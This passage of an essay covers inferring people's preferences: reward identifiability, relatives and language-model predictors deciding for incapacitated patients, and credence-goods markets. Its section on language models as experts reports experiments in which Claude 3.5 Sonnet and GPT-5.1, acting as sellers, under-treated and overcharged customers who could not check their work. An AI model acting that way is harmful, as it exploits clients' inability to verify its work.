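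The assumption it shares with people is partly false, though. Liu and colleagues also asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would take, using thousands of real decisions. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, whereas people's choices had a correlation of 0.48. Earlier research found that people also overestimate how rational others are, so a person who agrees with an assistant's guess may be making the same mistake. The sweets experiment couldn't detect this because it compared readings with one another, not with what the chooser really liked.

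Those models date from spring 2024, but newer ones also match people unevenly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine models that can interpret images. One task required a model to take the viewpoint of someone who sees less than it does. Without written reasoning, the models answered from their own viewpoint in 78% of trials, as young children tend to, but reasoning corrected several of them. In the other task, triangles moved in ways that most adults describe as deliberate, and the models attributed too little intention to them. The model closest to typical adults on one task was not the closest on the other.

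*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a test in which a model overlooked that someone can see what is in a transparent bag. It attributes many such errors to poor knowledge of the physical world rather than to an inability to represent what another person believes.

An observer also needs to know what else the person could have chosen. If the 5:50 was the only flight to Lisbon that a traveller could afford, booking it doesn't show how she feels about early mornings. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests of preference inference usually skip the step of identifying alternatives, and uses a language model to suggest them. The inference then also assumes that the model's general knowledge is reliable.

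### What remains open once the assumptions are in place

Suppose an observer does know how a person turns wants into choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what the observer still couldn't learn about those wants from unlimited amounts of different kinds of data. They call a reward function *partially identifiable* when the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

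Flawless choices reveal surprisingly little. If the man always takes what he likes best, his picking tea shows that he prefers it, but not by how much. Occasional lapses are more informative, provided they become rarer as the difference between the options grows. A common model of such lapses is

P(tea) = e^R(tea) / (e^R(tea) + e^R(coffee)).

If a man sometimes picks the drink he likes less, and these lapses follow the logistic formula exactly, then picking tea 73% of the time means he values it about one unit more than coffee, and picking it 88% of the time means about two units more. Another way to learn how strongly someone prefers one thing to another is to offer gambles, such as a choice between a sure cup of coffee and a 60% chance of tea.

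The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. A waiter doesn't need to know how much the man likes tea, since the waiter will bring it either way. An observer can ignore the ambiguity if the same action is best under every remaining candidate set of preferences.

Problems can arise when circumstances change. Before she had a baby, the parent might have booked flights with a short connection and caught the second plane nine times out of ten. Those bookings would reveal at most the average value to her of taking that chance, say 5. She may have valued catching the plane at 10 and missing it at −40, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Or she may have valued both outcomes at 5, because she didn't mind a night in an airport hotel. Her bookings would fit both explanations equally well.

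Now she has a pushchair and would miss half of these connections. The short connection is worth −15 under the first story but still worth 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function that fits the old circumstances perfectly can take almost any value in the new ones. They propose combining sources of data that have different ambiguities. In this case, a direct comparison between catching a plane and missing one would distinguish the two stories.

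If no such comparison is available, an assistant can choose cautiously. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose taking the action with the best worst-case result across all the candidates that fit the data. If a direct flight is worth 3 to the parent under either candidate, the assistant should book it. This gives up 2 if she doesn't mind missing planes, but avoids a loss of 15 if she does.

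All of this assumes that the observer is right about how the person chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct assumption does not guarantee a nearly correct inference. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, though behavioural research suggests that they give extra weight to the near future. Even a tiny error in the assumed rate can leave the inferred reward function at least half the maximum possible distance from the true one. A tiny error about the effects of actions can do the same. These are worst cases, and the typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which more accurate models of human choice produced better inferences.

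### What the proof rules out

The theorem shows that no observer can infer wants from behaviour without making assumptions, whether or not the observer has something to lose. The parent's sister can still infer what the parent wants because she shares assumptions with the parent, and a machine that shared them could do as well.

With added assumptions, inference can succeed completely in some settings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who judge an AI's behaviour without seeing all of it. If the designer knows how their beliefs about that behaviour shape their feedback, the designer can calculate exactly what the feedback leaves undetermined. Under some models of belief, nothing is left undetermined. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) still assumes roughly optimal players, but it only looks for a reward function that leads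 to the same strategic behaviour as the true one, which need not be an exact match.

The proof therefore supports the checking premise only for a machine that has a record of behaviour and no assumptions about people, and no current assistant is like that. A real assistant may rely on the same assumption both to guess a preference and to check the guess. Suppose an assistant assumes that anyone who books cheap flights cares most about price. It will choose the 5:50 for the parent, and if it then checks the booking against a year of her past purchases, it will approve. The purchases may be new evidence, but the assistant interprets them using the assumption that led to the booking, so the check can't show that the assumption is wrong.

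## Relatives who decide for patients, and a model that tries to

The theorem doesn't rule out people working out what others want, provided they share the right assumptions. Medicine offers a way to measure how well they do this. When a patient can no longer make decisions, a relative, known as a *surrogate*, usually decides for them. More than three-quarters of end-of-life situations involve a surrogate. Most surrogates have known the patient for years, care about them and will have to live with the outcome. Researchers have often compared surrogates' guesses about what patients want with what the patients themselves say.

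### What a surrogate has to do

Some people write an advance directive, which records the treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. Many never do, and no directive covers every situation. Under the law in most US states, clinicians then turn to a surrogate. If the patient hasn't chosen one, clinicians go down a ranked list of relatives to find one.

Surrogates are supposed to follow the standard of *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the example of a surrogate deciding whether a comatose patient should start dialysis. The surrogate should try to work out what the patient would have chosen in those circumstances, whatever the surrogate would want for themselves.

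*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors and relatives ought to act on the answer. Accuracy studies address only the factual question. Countries also differ in how much weight they give the answer. In Singapore, doctors deciding whether to resuscitate must consider the patient's best interests and don't have to follow the surrogate's instructions, as Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*.

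### How often relatives guess right

A comatose patient can't say whether a surrogate guessed their wishes correctly, so researchers ask people who can still decide. Typically, they ask a patient to imagine that a major stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake up. The patient says whether they would want the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

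In 2006 Shalowitz and co-authors reviewed 16 studies that used this method. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, which gave 19,526 pairs of answers to compare. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. More than nine in ten scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life, so many of the errors would have been serious in a real hospital.

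The two usual remedies made no difference. Surrogates were no more accurate when patients had picked them than when they came from the legal list of relatives, or when they had discussed treatment preferences with the patient beforehand. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

Surprisingly, discussion didn't help, and Shalowitz and colleagues say they don't know why surrogates are so often wrong. The discussions may have been too general. A woman may tell her husband that she never wants to be a burden without either of them working out what that implies about a feeding tube. Later research described in *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found that discussion did make surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. Some conversations may therefore make relatives more willing to answer without making their answers better. The evidence is mixed,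 though, since other studies have found that planning activities helped surrogates judge more precisely.

Surrogates also tend to assume that the patient wants what they themselves would want. This is a reasonable guess when the two people are alike, much as a waiter relies on shared assumptions to interpret a customer's order. It fails when the patient is unusual, or when the surrogate's feelings about losing the patient influence the decision. In a study during the Covid-19 pandemic, surrogates tended to choose more aggressive treatment than patients wanted.

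### How well partners think they know

A surrogate who knows they are guessing can look for more evidence, such as by asking the patient while there is still time. Meier and colleagues tested whether people know when they are guessing by surveying 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over whose partners also took part. Respondents rated how important various things would be to them in their last six months, such as living without pain or choosing where to die. They then guessed their partner's ratings for 11 of these on a four-point scale. They also answered three questions about medical treatment for themselves and for their partner.

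Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% of respondents gave exactly the right answer. On average they matched 5.1 of the 11 ratings, or 8.6 if "important" is counted the same as "very important" and "not so important" the same as "not important". They were most accurate about pain, with 7.5% putting their partner on the wrong side of the scale, and least accurate about where their partner wanted to die, with 42% doing so. More than a quarter were wrong about whether their partner would want to be resuscitated.

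Over 80% of respondents nonetheless said that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The more confident respondents were only slightly more accurate. Those who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well matched 0.66 more of the 11 ratings than those who said they knew them poorly. For the three treatment questions, the difference was 0.52, and 42% of the confident respondents were wrong about where their partner wanted to die. True accuracy may be lower, because some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together.

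Overconfidence makes checking seem unnecessary. A husband who feels sure he knows his wife's wishes has no reason to raise an unpleasant subject with her. Similarly, an AI assistant that is overconfident about a booking has no reason to message the customer.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Percentages like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often a surrogate would be right by chance. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom was having a stroke, and the companions who would act as their surrogates. In the first of four scenarios, the patient has had a stroke and can have either tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, or no treatment. Patients and surrogates gave the same answer in 96% of pairs.

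However, nearly everyone wanted the drug. Both people said yes in 191 of the 200 pairs, and both said no in one. Only the patient said yes in four pairs, and only the surrogate did in another four. So 97.5% of each group said yes. If each surrogate had been matched with a random patient, about 95.1% of pairs would have agreed (0.975² + 0.025²). The actual rate was 96%, less than one percentage point higher.

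A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the improvement that was possible. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C) = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is so low here because only five patients would have refused the drug, and their surrogates predicted one of those refusals.

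The other three scenarios each paired the drug with a different alternative: a procedure to remove the clot, a place in an ordinary clinical trial, and a place in a trial that assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. The last column, calculated from the counts Bryant and colleagues published, gives the score surrogates would have earned if all of them had given the answer most patients gave.

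| Choice | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | If all surrogates gave the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 95% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
| Drug or clot removal | 87% | 86% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| Drug or ordinary trial | 74% | 71% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
| Drug or adaptive trial | 49% | 50% | −0.02 | 58% |

In every scenario, the surrogates would have done better by ignoring what they knew about the patient and choosing what most people wanted. To do that, they would have needed to know what most people wanted, which is far from obvious for an unfamiliar kind of trial.

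Bryant and colleagues object that kappa is misleading here. When almost everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that even a few mismatches push kappa towards zero. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when answers are lopsided. AC1 is 0.96 for the first scenario and 0.87 for the second, but still about zero for the last. They are right that the first kappa is fragile, since it would have risen from 0.18 to about 0.35 if surrogates had recognised two of the five refusers instead of one.

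The 96% is the better measure of how many stroke patients would get the treatment they prefer, while kappa is more useful for finding out whether a surrogate knows something about the patient that a stranger would not. Preferences that almost everyone shares are easy to satisfy even when nobody states them, so knowing the patient matters mainly when the patient wants something unusual. Surrogates in this study mostly missed unusual preferences, identifying two of the 19 patients who wanted the clot removed.

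The surrogates also rated, from 0 to 10, how sure they were that they had matched the patient. Their average rating fell from 8.4 in the first scenario to 7.5 in the last, while agreement fell from 96% to 49%. These ratings aren't probabilities, but they suggest that surrogates noticed the questions getting harder and underestimated by how much.

The Swiss couples show a similar pattern. About 95% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to regain the ability to decide, 63% wanted resuscitation in their current health, and 59% would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. A stranger who gave the majority answer to all three questions would average about 2.2 correct answers, but the partners averaged 1.9. Part of the gap is because partners could say they had no idea, which counted as a miss.

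### A rule that has never met the patient

Doctors could perhaps consult public opinion to predict what a patient would want, and Shalowitz and colleagues tested this idea with a very simple rule. From opinion surveys, they concluded that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. They applied the rule to every patient in the earlier scenarios that gave enough information. It predicted 78.5% of choices correctly, and surrogates predicted 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are above the review's 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions such as coma. The comparison is rough because many scenarios described the chance of recovery with words such as "unlikely" instead of a number, so the researchers had to decide what the rule would predict.

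The rule uses no information about the patient and has no stake in the outcome, yet it did as well as patients' husbands, wives and children. This is a problem for the stake premise if a stake is supposed to make someone's guesses accurate. A defender could reply that the surrogates had no stake in their answers to a questionnaire, and would think harder if a life depended on those answers. They might, but Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that grief and stress make surrogates less accurate in real cases.

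A better rule would account for differences between patients. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. Large surveys would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record their age, religion, education, attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then use the choices of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably have chosen.

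### A model trained on the patient's own answers

Critics of this proposal objected to doctors treating patients according to the preferences of their demographic group. In response, Rid, Wendler and others proposed a *personalised* predictor, a language model further trained on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records or answers to questions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* and say that a full prototype doesn't yet exist. They point to a related system, built with other machine-learning methods, that predicted up to 70.6% of choices. Two of its developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier argued that such predictors were unlikely to work in the near future.

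Tests of language models have produced very different scores. Sim and colleagues had 15 people in Singapore set up a proxy built on GPT-4o and then ask it about five scenarios involving cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). These ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing over what to do. The participants agreed with 86.7% of the proxy's decisions. The study didn't include surrogates, so we can't tell whether a relative would have done worse. However, six participants couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. If such a person loses the ability to decide, the alternative to a model may be a doctor or public guardian who has never met them.

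In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by contrast, GPT-4 predicted 53% of patients' choices between two treatments after seeing five of their earlier choices, which is little better than chance. It predicted 64% after seeing ten, and more examples brought no further improvement. The 50 patients were synthetic, created from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, and the treatments differed in expected survival, side effects on health and cost. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's choices between two transplant candidates who differed in age, number of children and drinking habits. This barely improved the models' predictions of the person's other choices, while simple models trained for the task did much better. So a language model doesn't reliably learn what someone wants from a short list of their choices, and the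 high agreement that Sim and colleagues found may not carry over to other patients or other kinds of decision.

### Choices that nobody can confirm

All of these scores, for both relatives and models, compare a guess with a hypothetical choice by someone well enough to answer. The decisions that matter are for people who can't answer and whose wishes may have changed since they were last asked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Even with a perfect record of what such a patient said, a relative or a model could still choose wrongly.

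Waiting for the outcome doesn't solve the problem. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody will learn whether that was right. Earp and colleagues add that even a patient who recovers may not be able to settle the matter, because a serious illness can change what a person values. She may be glad that the doctors treated her, even though she would have refused a month earlier. They suggest comparing predictions for people who are close to losing capacity with what these people say shortly beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards. This would make the test more realistic but would still miss everyone who never recovers.

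Once the patient has lost capacity, the checking premise is therefore true of these decisions, but it applies to a daughter as much as to a machine. Both can check a guess only while the patient can still reply. Earp and colleagues report a proposal by the bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style for a predictor to draft an advance directive, which the person would approve or correct while still well. The corrections would be evidence that the model hadn't used in making its guess.

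### Whether a predictor adds anything

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor is useless whatever records the patient has left. Suppose a woman's emails and messages include relevant evidence, such as a message telling her brother that she would never want to live on a ventilator. Her family can read the message and doesn't need a model to interpret it. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still give an answer, but it will have to rely on patterns in what other people write. It may also phrase the answer in the woman's style, so that her family mistakes a guess about people in general for something she believed.

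Marchegiani adds that training discards information the family would need. The message may have been a joke, or she may have sent it fifteen years ago on the day her father died. A model trained on the message keeps no record of when she wrote it, to whom, or in what mood. Marchegiani proposes replacing the predictor with a search tool that would find relevant statements in the patient's records and show them word for word, with their date and source, grouped by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them.

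This is a good argument against a model trained on old emails that presents its output as the patient's voice. It is weaker when the evidence is relevant but inconclusive, as most evidence about people's wishes is. A woman who has answered thirty dilemmas about pain, independence and length of life hasn't said whether she would want a ventilator for pneumonia next winter, but her answers together may make one choice much more likely. A search tool leaves surrogates to draw that conclusion, and they were no more accurate after discussing treatment with the patient. A model might do better, but the small study by Sim and colleagues included no surrogates for comparison.

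Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. That is close to how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks later. Marchegiani replies that the study put each interview directly into the model's instructions instead of training the model on it. Years of emails would be too long to include this way, and she expects training to work less well. A model could avoid both problems by reading a short set of answers that the patient gave for this purpose. It could also quote the answers it relied on, so that the family could compare its conclusion with the patient's own words.

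### Accuracy and respect

A prediction can be right for reasons unrelated to the patient's values. In one of Marchegiani's examples, a model has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. If it correctly predicts that a patient with those habits would refuse too, her family might still feel that nobody had considered what she cared about. On this view, substituted judgment is valuable because it continues the patient's control over her own life, which a prediction based on her food and film choices doesn't do, even if it is correct.

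In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that their predictor is meant to infer the patient's underlying values first and then predict her choice from them. They also hold that matching the patient's choice is only one way of respecting her. It is hard to establish whether a language model would actually use her values to reach its prediction. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version that would show which values led to each recommendation and point out tensions between them. That would let a patient correct the model while she still can, though the reasons a model gives may differ from what actually produced its answer.

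The objection also applies to relatives. A husband who assumes his wife wants what he wants isn't consulting her values either, even when he turns out to be right. A patient can also give a prediction authority it would otherwise lack. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people say in their advance directive whether they would want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. If a woman has chosen the predictor, knowing how it works, following it respects her own decision.

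### What else a surrogate may weigh

Some writers worry more about a predictor that works well. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that surrogates and doctors might then feel morally, or even legally, obliged to follow it, and so lose the freedom to do what they think is best for the patient now. Suppose a man always said he would refuse treatment if he developed dementia. He now has dementia, seems to enjoy his days, and has caught an infection that antibiotics would cure. A predictor would predict that he would have refused the antibiotics. His daughter may think he should get them anyway, and many people would agree with her.

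This disagreement is about the moral half of substituted judgment, the claim that the patient's earlier preference should decide the matter. A more accurate answer to the factual question can't resolve the disagreement, but it can make it easier to see. The daughter might otherwise persuade herself that her father would have changed his mind, but with a prediction she would have to admit that she was overruling him for his own good, and defend that.

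Relatives also have interests of their own. Shalowitz and colleagues note that deciding may help a family come to terms with what is happening or may burden them at a very hard time, and the few studies of this question didn't show which effect was stronger. Some patients might accept a less accurate decision if it came from their wife, while others might want to spare her from having to decide. The mildest use Shalowitz and colleagues consider for a predictor would leave the decision to the family and tell them, for example, that 90% of similar patients want a breathing tube in this situation.

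Accuracy studies count a surrogate as wrong whenever the surrogate's answer differs from the patient's, whether the difference was a mistake or deliberate. That is fair if the surrogate was trying to predict the patient's choice, but some may have answered as they would in a hospital, where they would also consider suffering, the rest of the family and what they could bear to have done. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking each surrogate both what the patient would choose and what the surrogate would do.

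## Clients who cannot judge their doctor, lawyer or mechanic

People often hand decisions to strangers who know far more about the job than they do. A driver may pay a mechanic to replace a part without ever learning whether the old one was worn out. People rely on doctors, lawyers and plumbers in the same way, and most would be worse off if they refused to. Anyone who argues that people shouldn't delegate what they can't check has to explain why these arrangements work as well as they do.

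### Goods that buyers cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying, but has to drink wine to find out whether it is any good. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer may never be able to judge. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) define it as a good whose buyer can see how well things turned out, but not whether she bought what she needed. For example, a driver whose car runs after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheaper one would have worked.

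The flight to Lisbon is partly a credence good. The parent will find out whether the day was bearable, but not whether the assistant passed over a better flight, unless she repeats the search she wanted to avoid.

An expert who knows what the buyer needs can cheat her in three ways. Suppose a mechanic charges €60 for a minor repair that costs €20 to do, and €80 for a major repair that costs €60. The major repair fixes both small and large faults, but the minor one fixes only small faults. A running car is worth €100 to the driver.

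| Case | Fault | Work done | Bill | Driver's gain | Mechanic's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Small | Minor | €60 | €40 | €40 |
| Honest | Large | Major | €80 | €20 | €20 |
| Overcharging | Small | Minor | €80 | €20 | €60 |
| Over-treatment | Small | Major | €80 | €20 | €20 |
| Under-treatment | Large | Minor | €60 | −€60 | €40 |

If a running car is worth €100 to a driver and she pays €80 for a repair, she is €20 ahead whether the mechanic honestly fixed a large fault, overcharged her for fixing a small one, or did more work than a small one needed. She can't tell these cases apart, because the car runs and the bill is the same in each. She can detect only under-treatment, because the car still doesn't run.

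At these prices, a mechanic earns less from over-treatment than from honest work. Over-treatment pays only when the bigger job has the bigger margin, as it sometimes does in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues cite studies in which the rate of caesarean births rose with the difference in fees between a caesarean and an ordinary delivery. They also mention a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

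### Why such markets fail, and what holds them up

George Akerlof showed in 1970 how ignorance on one side can destroy a market. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average quality of the cars for sale drops and the price falls again.

The garage can fail for a similar reason. A mechanic who cares only about money and faces no safeguards will do the minor repair every time and bill €80 for it, for a profit of €60. If half of all faults are large, the driver gains €20 half the time and loses €80 the other half, an average loss of €30. Suppose each could make €16 by doing something else. A repair that works half the time is worth €50 to the driver, so she would accept a bill of at most €34. At that price the mechanic would make only €14, so he closes the garage. Honest repairs would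 have produced €60 per customer for the two to share, but they end up with €16 each.

Kenneth Arrow had explained in 1963 how medicine copes with this kind of ignorance. A patient can't try out an operation before buying it and often can't judge it afterwards, so medicine depends on arrangements that a greengrocer doesn't need. Patients expect a doctor to put their health before his income, and licensing keeps untrained people out of the profession. Akerlof's remedies, which included guarantees, brand names and licences, also let clients rely on work they can't judge.

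### Testing the supports in a laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested four such supports on 936 undergraduates. Each group had four sellers and four customers, who traded for 16 rounds using the garage's costs and values divided by ten. Sellers posted prices, and customers decided whether to buy without knowing which problem they had. The seller then learned the customer's problem, chose a treatment and sent a bill.

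The researchers switched each support on or off, which gave 16 versions of the market:

- *Liability* meant that the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- *Verifiability* meant that the seller could bill only for the treatment provided.
- *Reputation* meant that customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they couldn't see how those sellers had treated others.
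- *Competition* meant that customers could choose among all four sellers.

The table shows the results for eight of the versions. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved, and under-treatment is the share of large problems that got the small treatment.

| Supports in place | Customers who bought | Under-treatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
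| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Competition, reputation and verifiability | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | Impossible | 92% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Reputation brought in more customers when there was no other safeguard and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers under-treated as often as before. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that customers may have become too trusting because they could recognise sellers. Competition lowered prices but did not make sellers more honest.

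In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller who can bill only for the work he has done will choose the job with the larger margin, so he can set equal margins to show that he has no reason to cheat, for instance by charging €30 and €70 in the garage example. Hardly any sellers did this. In the two versions with verifiability but no reputation or competition, about 95% of the price pairs gave the small treatment the larger margin. The most common pair was the original one in the garage example, which splits the gains equally if the seller is honest but lets him earn more by under-treating.

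Under liability, the experiment's rules removed the option of under-treating, and no seller ever paid damages. The result therefore shows the value of a guaranteed outcome, but it doesn't prove that experts behave well when they have something to lose, and it leaves open whether the threat of a lawsuit would have produced the same outcome. Sellers in the other versions did have money at stake, and it gave them a reason to cheat. Even so, 27% of sellers in the market with no supports provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, though nobody could have punished them for doing otherwise. Guilt would explain this according to the essay on trust and pain, but the experiment didn't measure it.

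### Language models in the expert's role

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested a language model in a market where customers could not judge the seller's work. People bought once from either human sellers or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to maximise the income of the person it sold for. Without safeguards such as liability, 66% of customers bought when the sellers were human, and 44% to 50% bought when the seller was the model. Customers had good reason to be more wary of the model, which under-treated and overcharged every time, while only 15 to 20% of the human sellers' decisions involved overcharging. The human market earned 61% of the maximum possible income, and the markets with the model earned 37% or 38%. With liability, customers were about equally willing to buy from either, and the markets did equally well.

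In another part of the study, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. When customers couldn't see the goal, 53% of them picked a model maximising the seller's income, probably because it charged less. When they could see it, that share fell to 11%, and the share who picked a model maximising the two sides' combined income rose from 20% to 58%. Efficiency rose from 52% to 74%, with no liability. Human experts can't prove their goals to customers in this way. It worked here because the experimenter vouched for the model's goal, and real customers would need somebody to do the same.

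Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both sellers and customers for 16 rounds, and compared the results with the human data from 2011. In the market with competition and no other support, human sellers had under-treated 73% of customers with large problems. GPT-5.1 under-treated 99.8% of them when it had no stated goal, and 1.7% when it was given one added sentence instructing it to care only about fairness between itself and the customer.

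The model had nothing to lose in either case, so its stake can't explain the difference. This counts against the stake premise, at least as a claim that only a delegate with something to lose will treat people well. A defender could reply that somebody has to write the sentence about fairness and needs a reason to write it, so the stake that matters may belong to the company that deploys the model.

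These results don't show how a commercial assistant behaves by default. The prompt told GPT-5.1 to pretend to be a participant, stay in character and find a strategy, which encourages a model to play to win. An instruction to be fair isn't always enough, either. When Erlei gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a similar instruction in a simulated market with verifiability, it still under-treated about half of the customers with large problems.

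A client's own AI may do little to protect her from a dishonest expert. The simulated customers looked at prices and ignored what the margins implied about the seller's motives. When sellers were maximising their own income, customers did worse if they could recognise each seller, because they kept going back for the low prices. The four customers in a market then earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds, when they would have made about $102 by never buying.

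### When the client also knows something

All the customers in these experiments want their problem solved and value that equally. The expert knows which treatment will solve it, and the customer has nothing useful to tell him, though real clients often do.

Suppose the driver's car has a large fault and she plans to scrap it in a month, so a running car is worth only €50 to her. A €30 patch that lasts five weeks would leave her €20 better off, while the full €80 repair would leave her €30 worse off. The mechanic knows about the patch and she knows she will scrap the car, but if neither tells the other, he does the full repair. He has been honest, he has billed for the work he did, and the car runs, so she would get the wrong job even with every support in the 2011 experiment in place.

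The driver and the mechanic each lack information the other has, and each one's ignorance keeps the other from finding out. She doesn't know the car could be patched, so she never mentions that she plans to scrap it. The mechanic doesn't bring up the patch because he assumes, as most drivers would want him to, that she means to keep the car.

Good professionals are used to clients who don't know which facts matter. A surgeon who is about to operate on a hand asks what the patient does for a living, because a pianist may need a different operation. Surgeons learn from years of practice which facts about a patient's life can affect that choice. An AI assistant booking a parent's flight is in a similar position, since it knows the fare rules and the parent knows about the baby. But people give an AI assistant a much wider range of tasks than they give a surgeon, so it needs to know which questions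 to ask about flights, gifts, tax returns and many other things.

This weakens the counterargument based on experts. The mechanic example shows that people can sensibly rely on someone whose methods they can't judge. But most drivers want the same thing from a garage, so a mechanic rarely has to guess their aims, and the example doesn't show that people can sensibly rely on someone who does.

### How people fill the gaps in a contract

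Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it doesn't specify what to do in every situation, which is true of nearly all contracts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argued in 2019 that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete in the same way. In one of their examples, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward doesn't cover vases, while a human worker would walk around it even if their contract didn't cover vases either.

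A worker's contract is supplemented by unwritten rules. Courts read implied terms into agreements, and colleagues and employers disapprove of people who break things. The worker knows roughly how they would all react if he knocked over a vase, and he expects trouble if he ignores that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need some way to learn and respond to the same norms.

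A worker learns the missing term from norms, which also give him a reason to follow it. A language model may learn such terms from its training, and most current models could say that a removal man should go round the vase. The stake premise applies to the reason for following them, though GPT-5.1's response to one sentence about fairness suggests that an instruction can sometimes have the same effect as a penalty.

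Neither helps much with an unusual preference. When a contract doesn't cover an issue, courts often supply the term that most people in that position would have agreed to. Like the rule that predicted patients' choices from public opinion, this works poorly for people whose preferences are unusual. A machine can infer from norms that people want the vase left standing, but not how much this parent would pay to avoid a second change of planes.

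### Which supports reach an AI

Several safeguards apply to a human professional at once. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues ask whether the safeguards in US agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would carry over to AI. They conclude that these safeguards do not currently carry over, partly because the law assumes a single agent, whereas several parties shape what an AI assistant does: the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the one that built the product, and the user.

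A client would gain nothing by suing a model, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. She could sue one of the companies behind it, but Cheong and colleagues expect her to struggle to show which one was at fault. An outsider can't easily tell whether a bad result came from careless testing, a risk the company knew about or a deliberate trade-off. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, but courts decide what counts as the course of work by considering things like drunkenness and personal motives, which don't apply to software. Cheong and colleagues suggest making companies pay for certain kinds of harm without proof of fault, and having courts presume against whoever holds the evidence.

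Even a generous court would struggle to verify unstated preferences. If the assistant books no place for the baby, the parent can point to the ticket, but if it books a journey with two changes, she has to prove that she would have paid €40 to avoid one of them. Dulleck and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a patient's pain, which a court can't measure.

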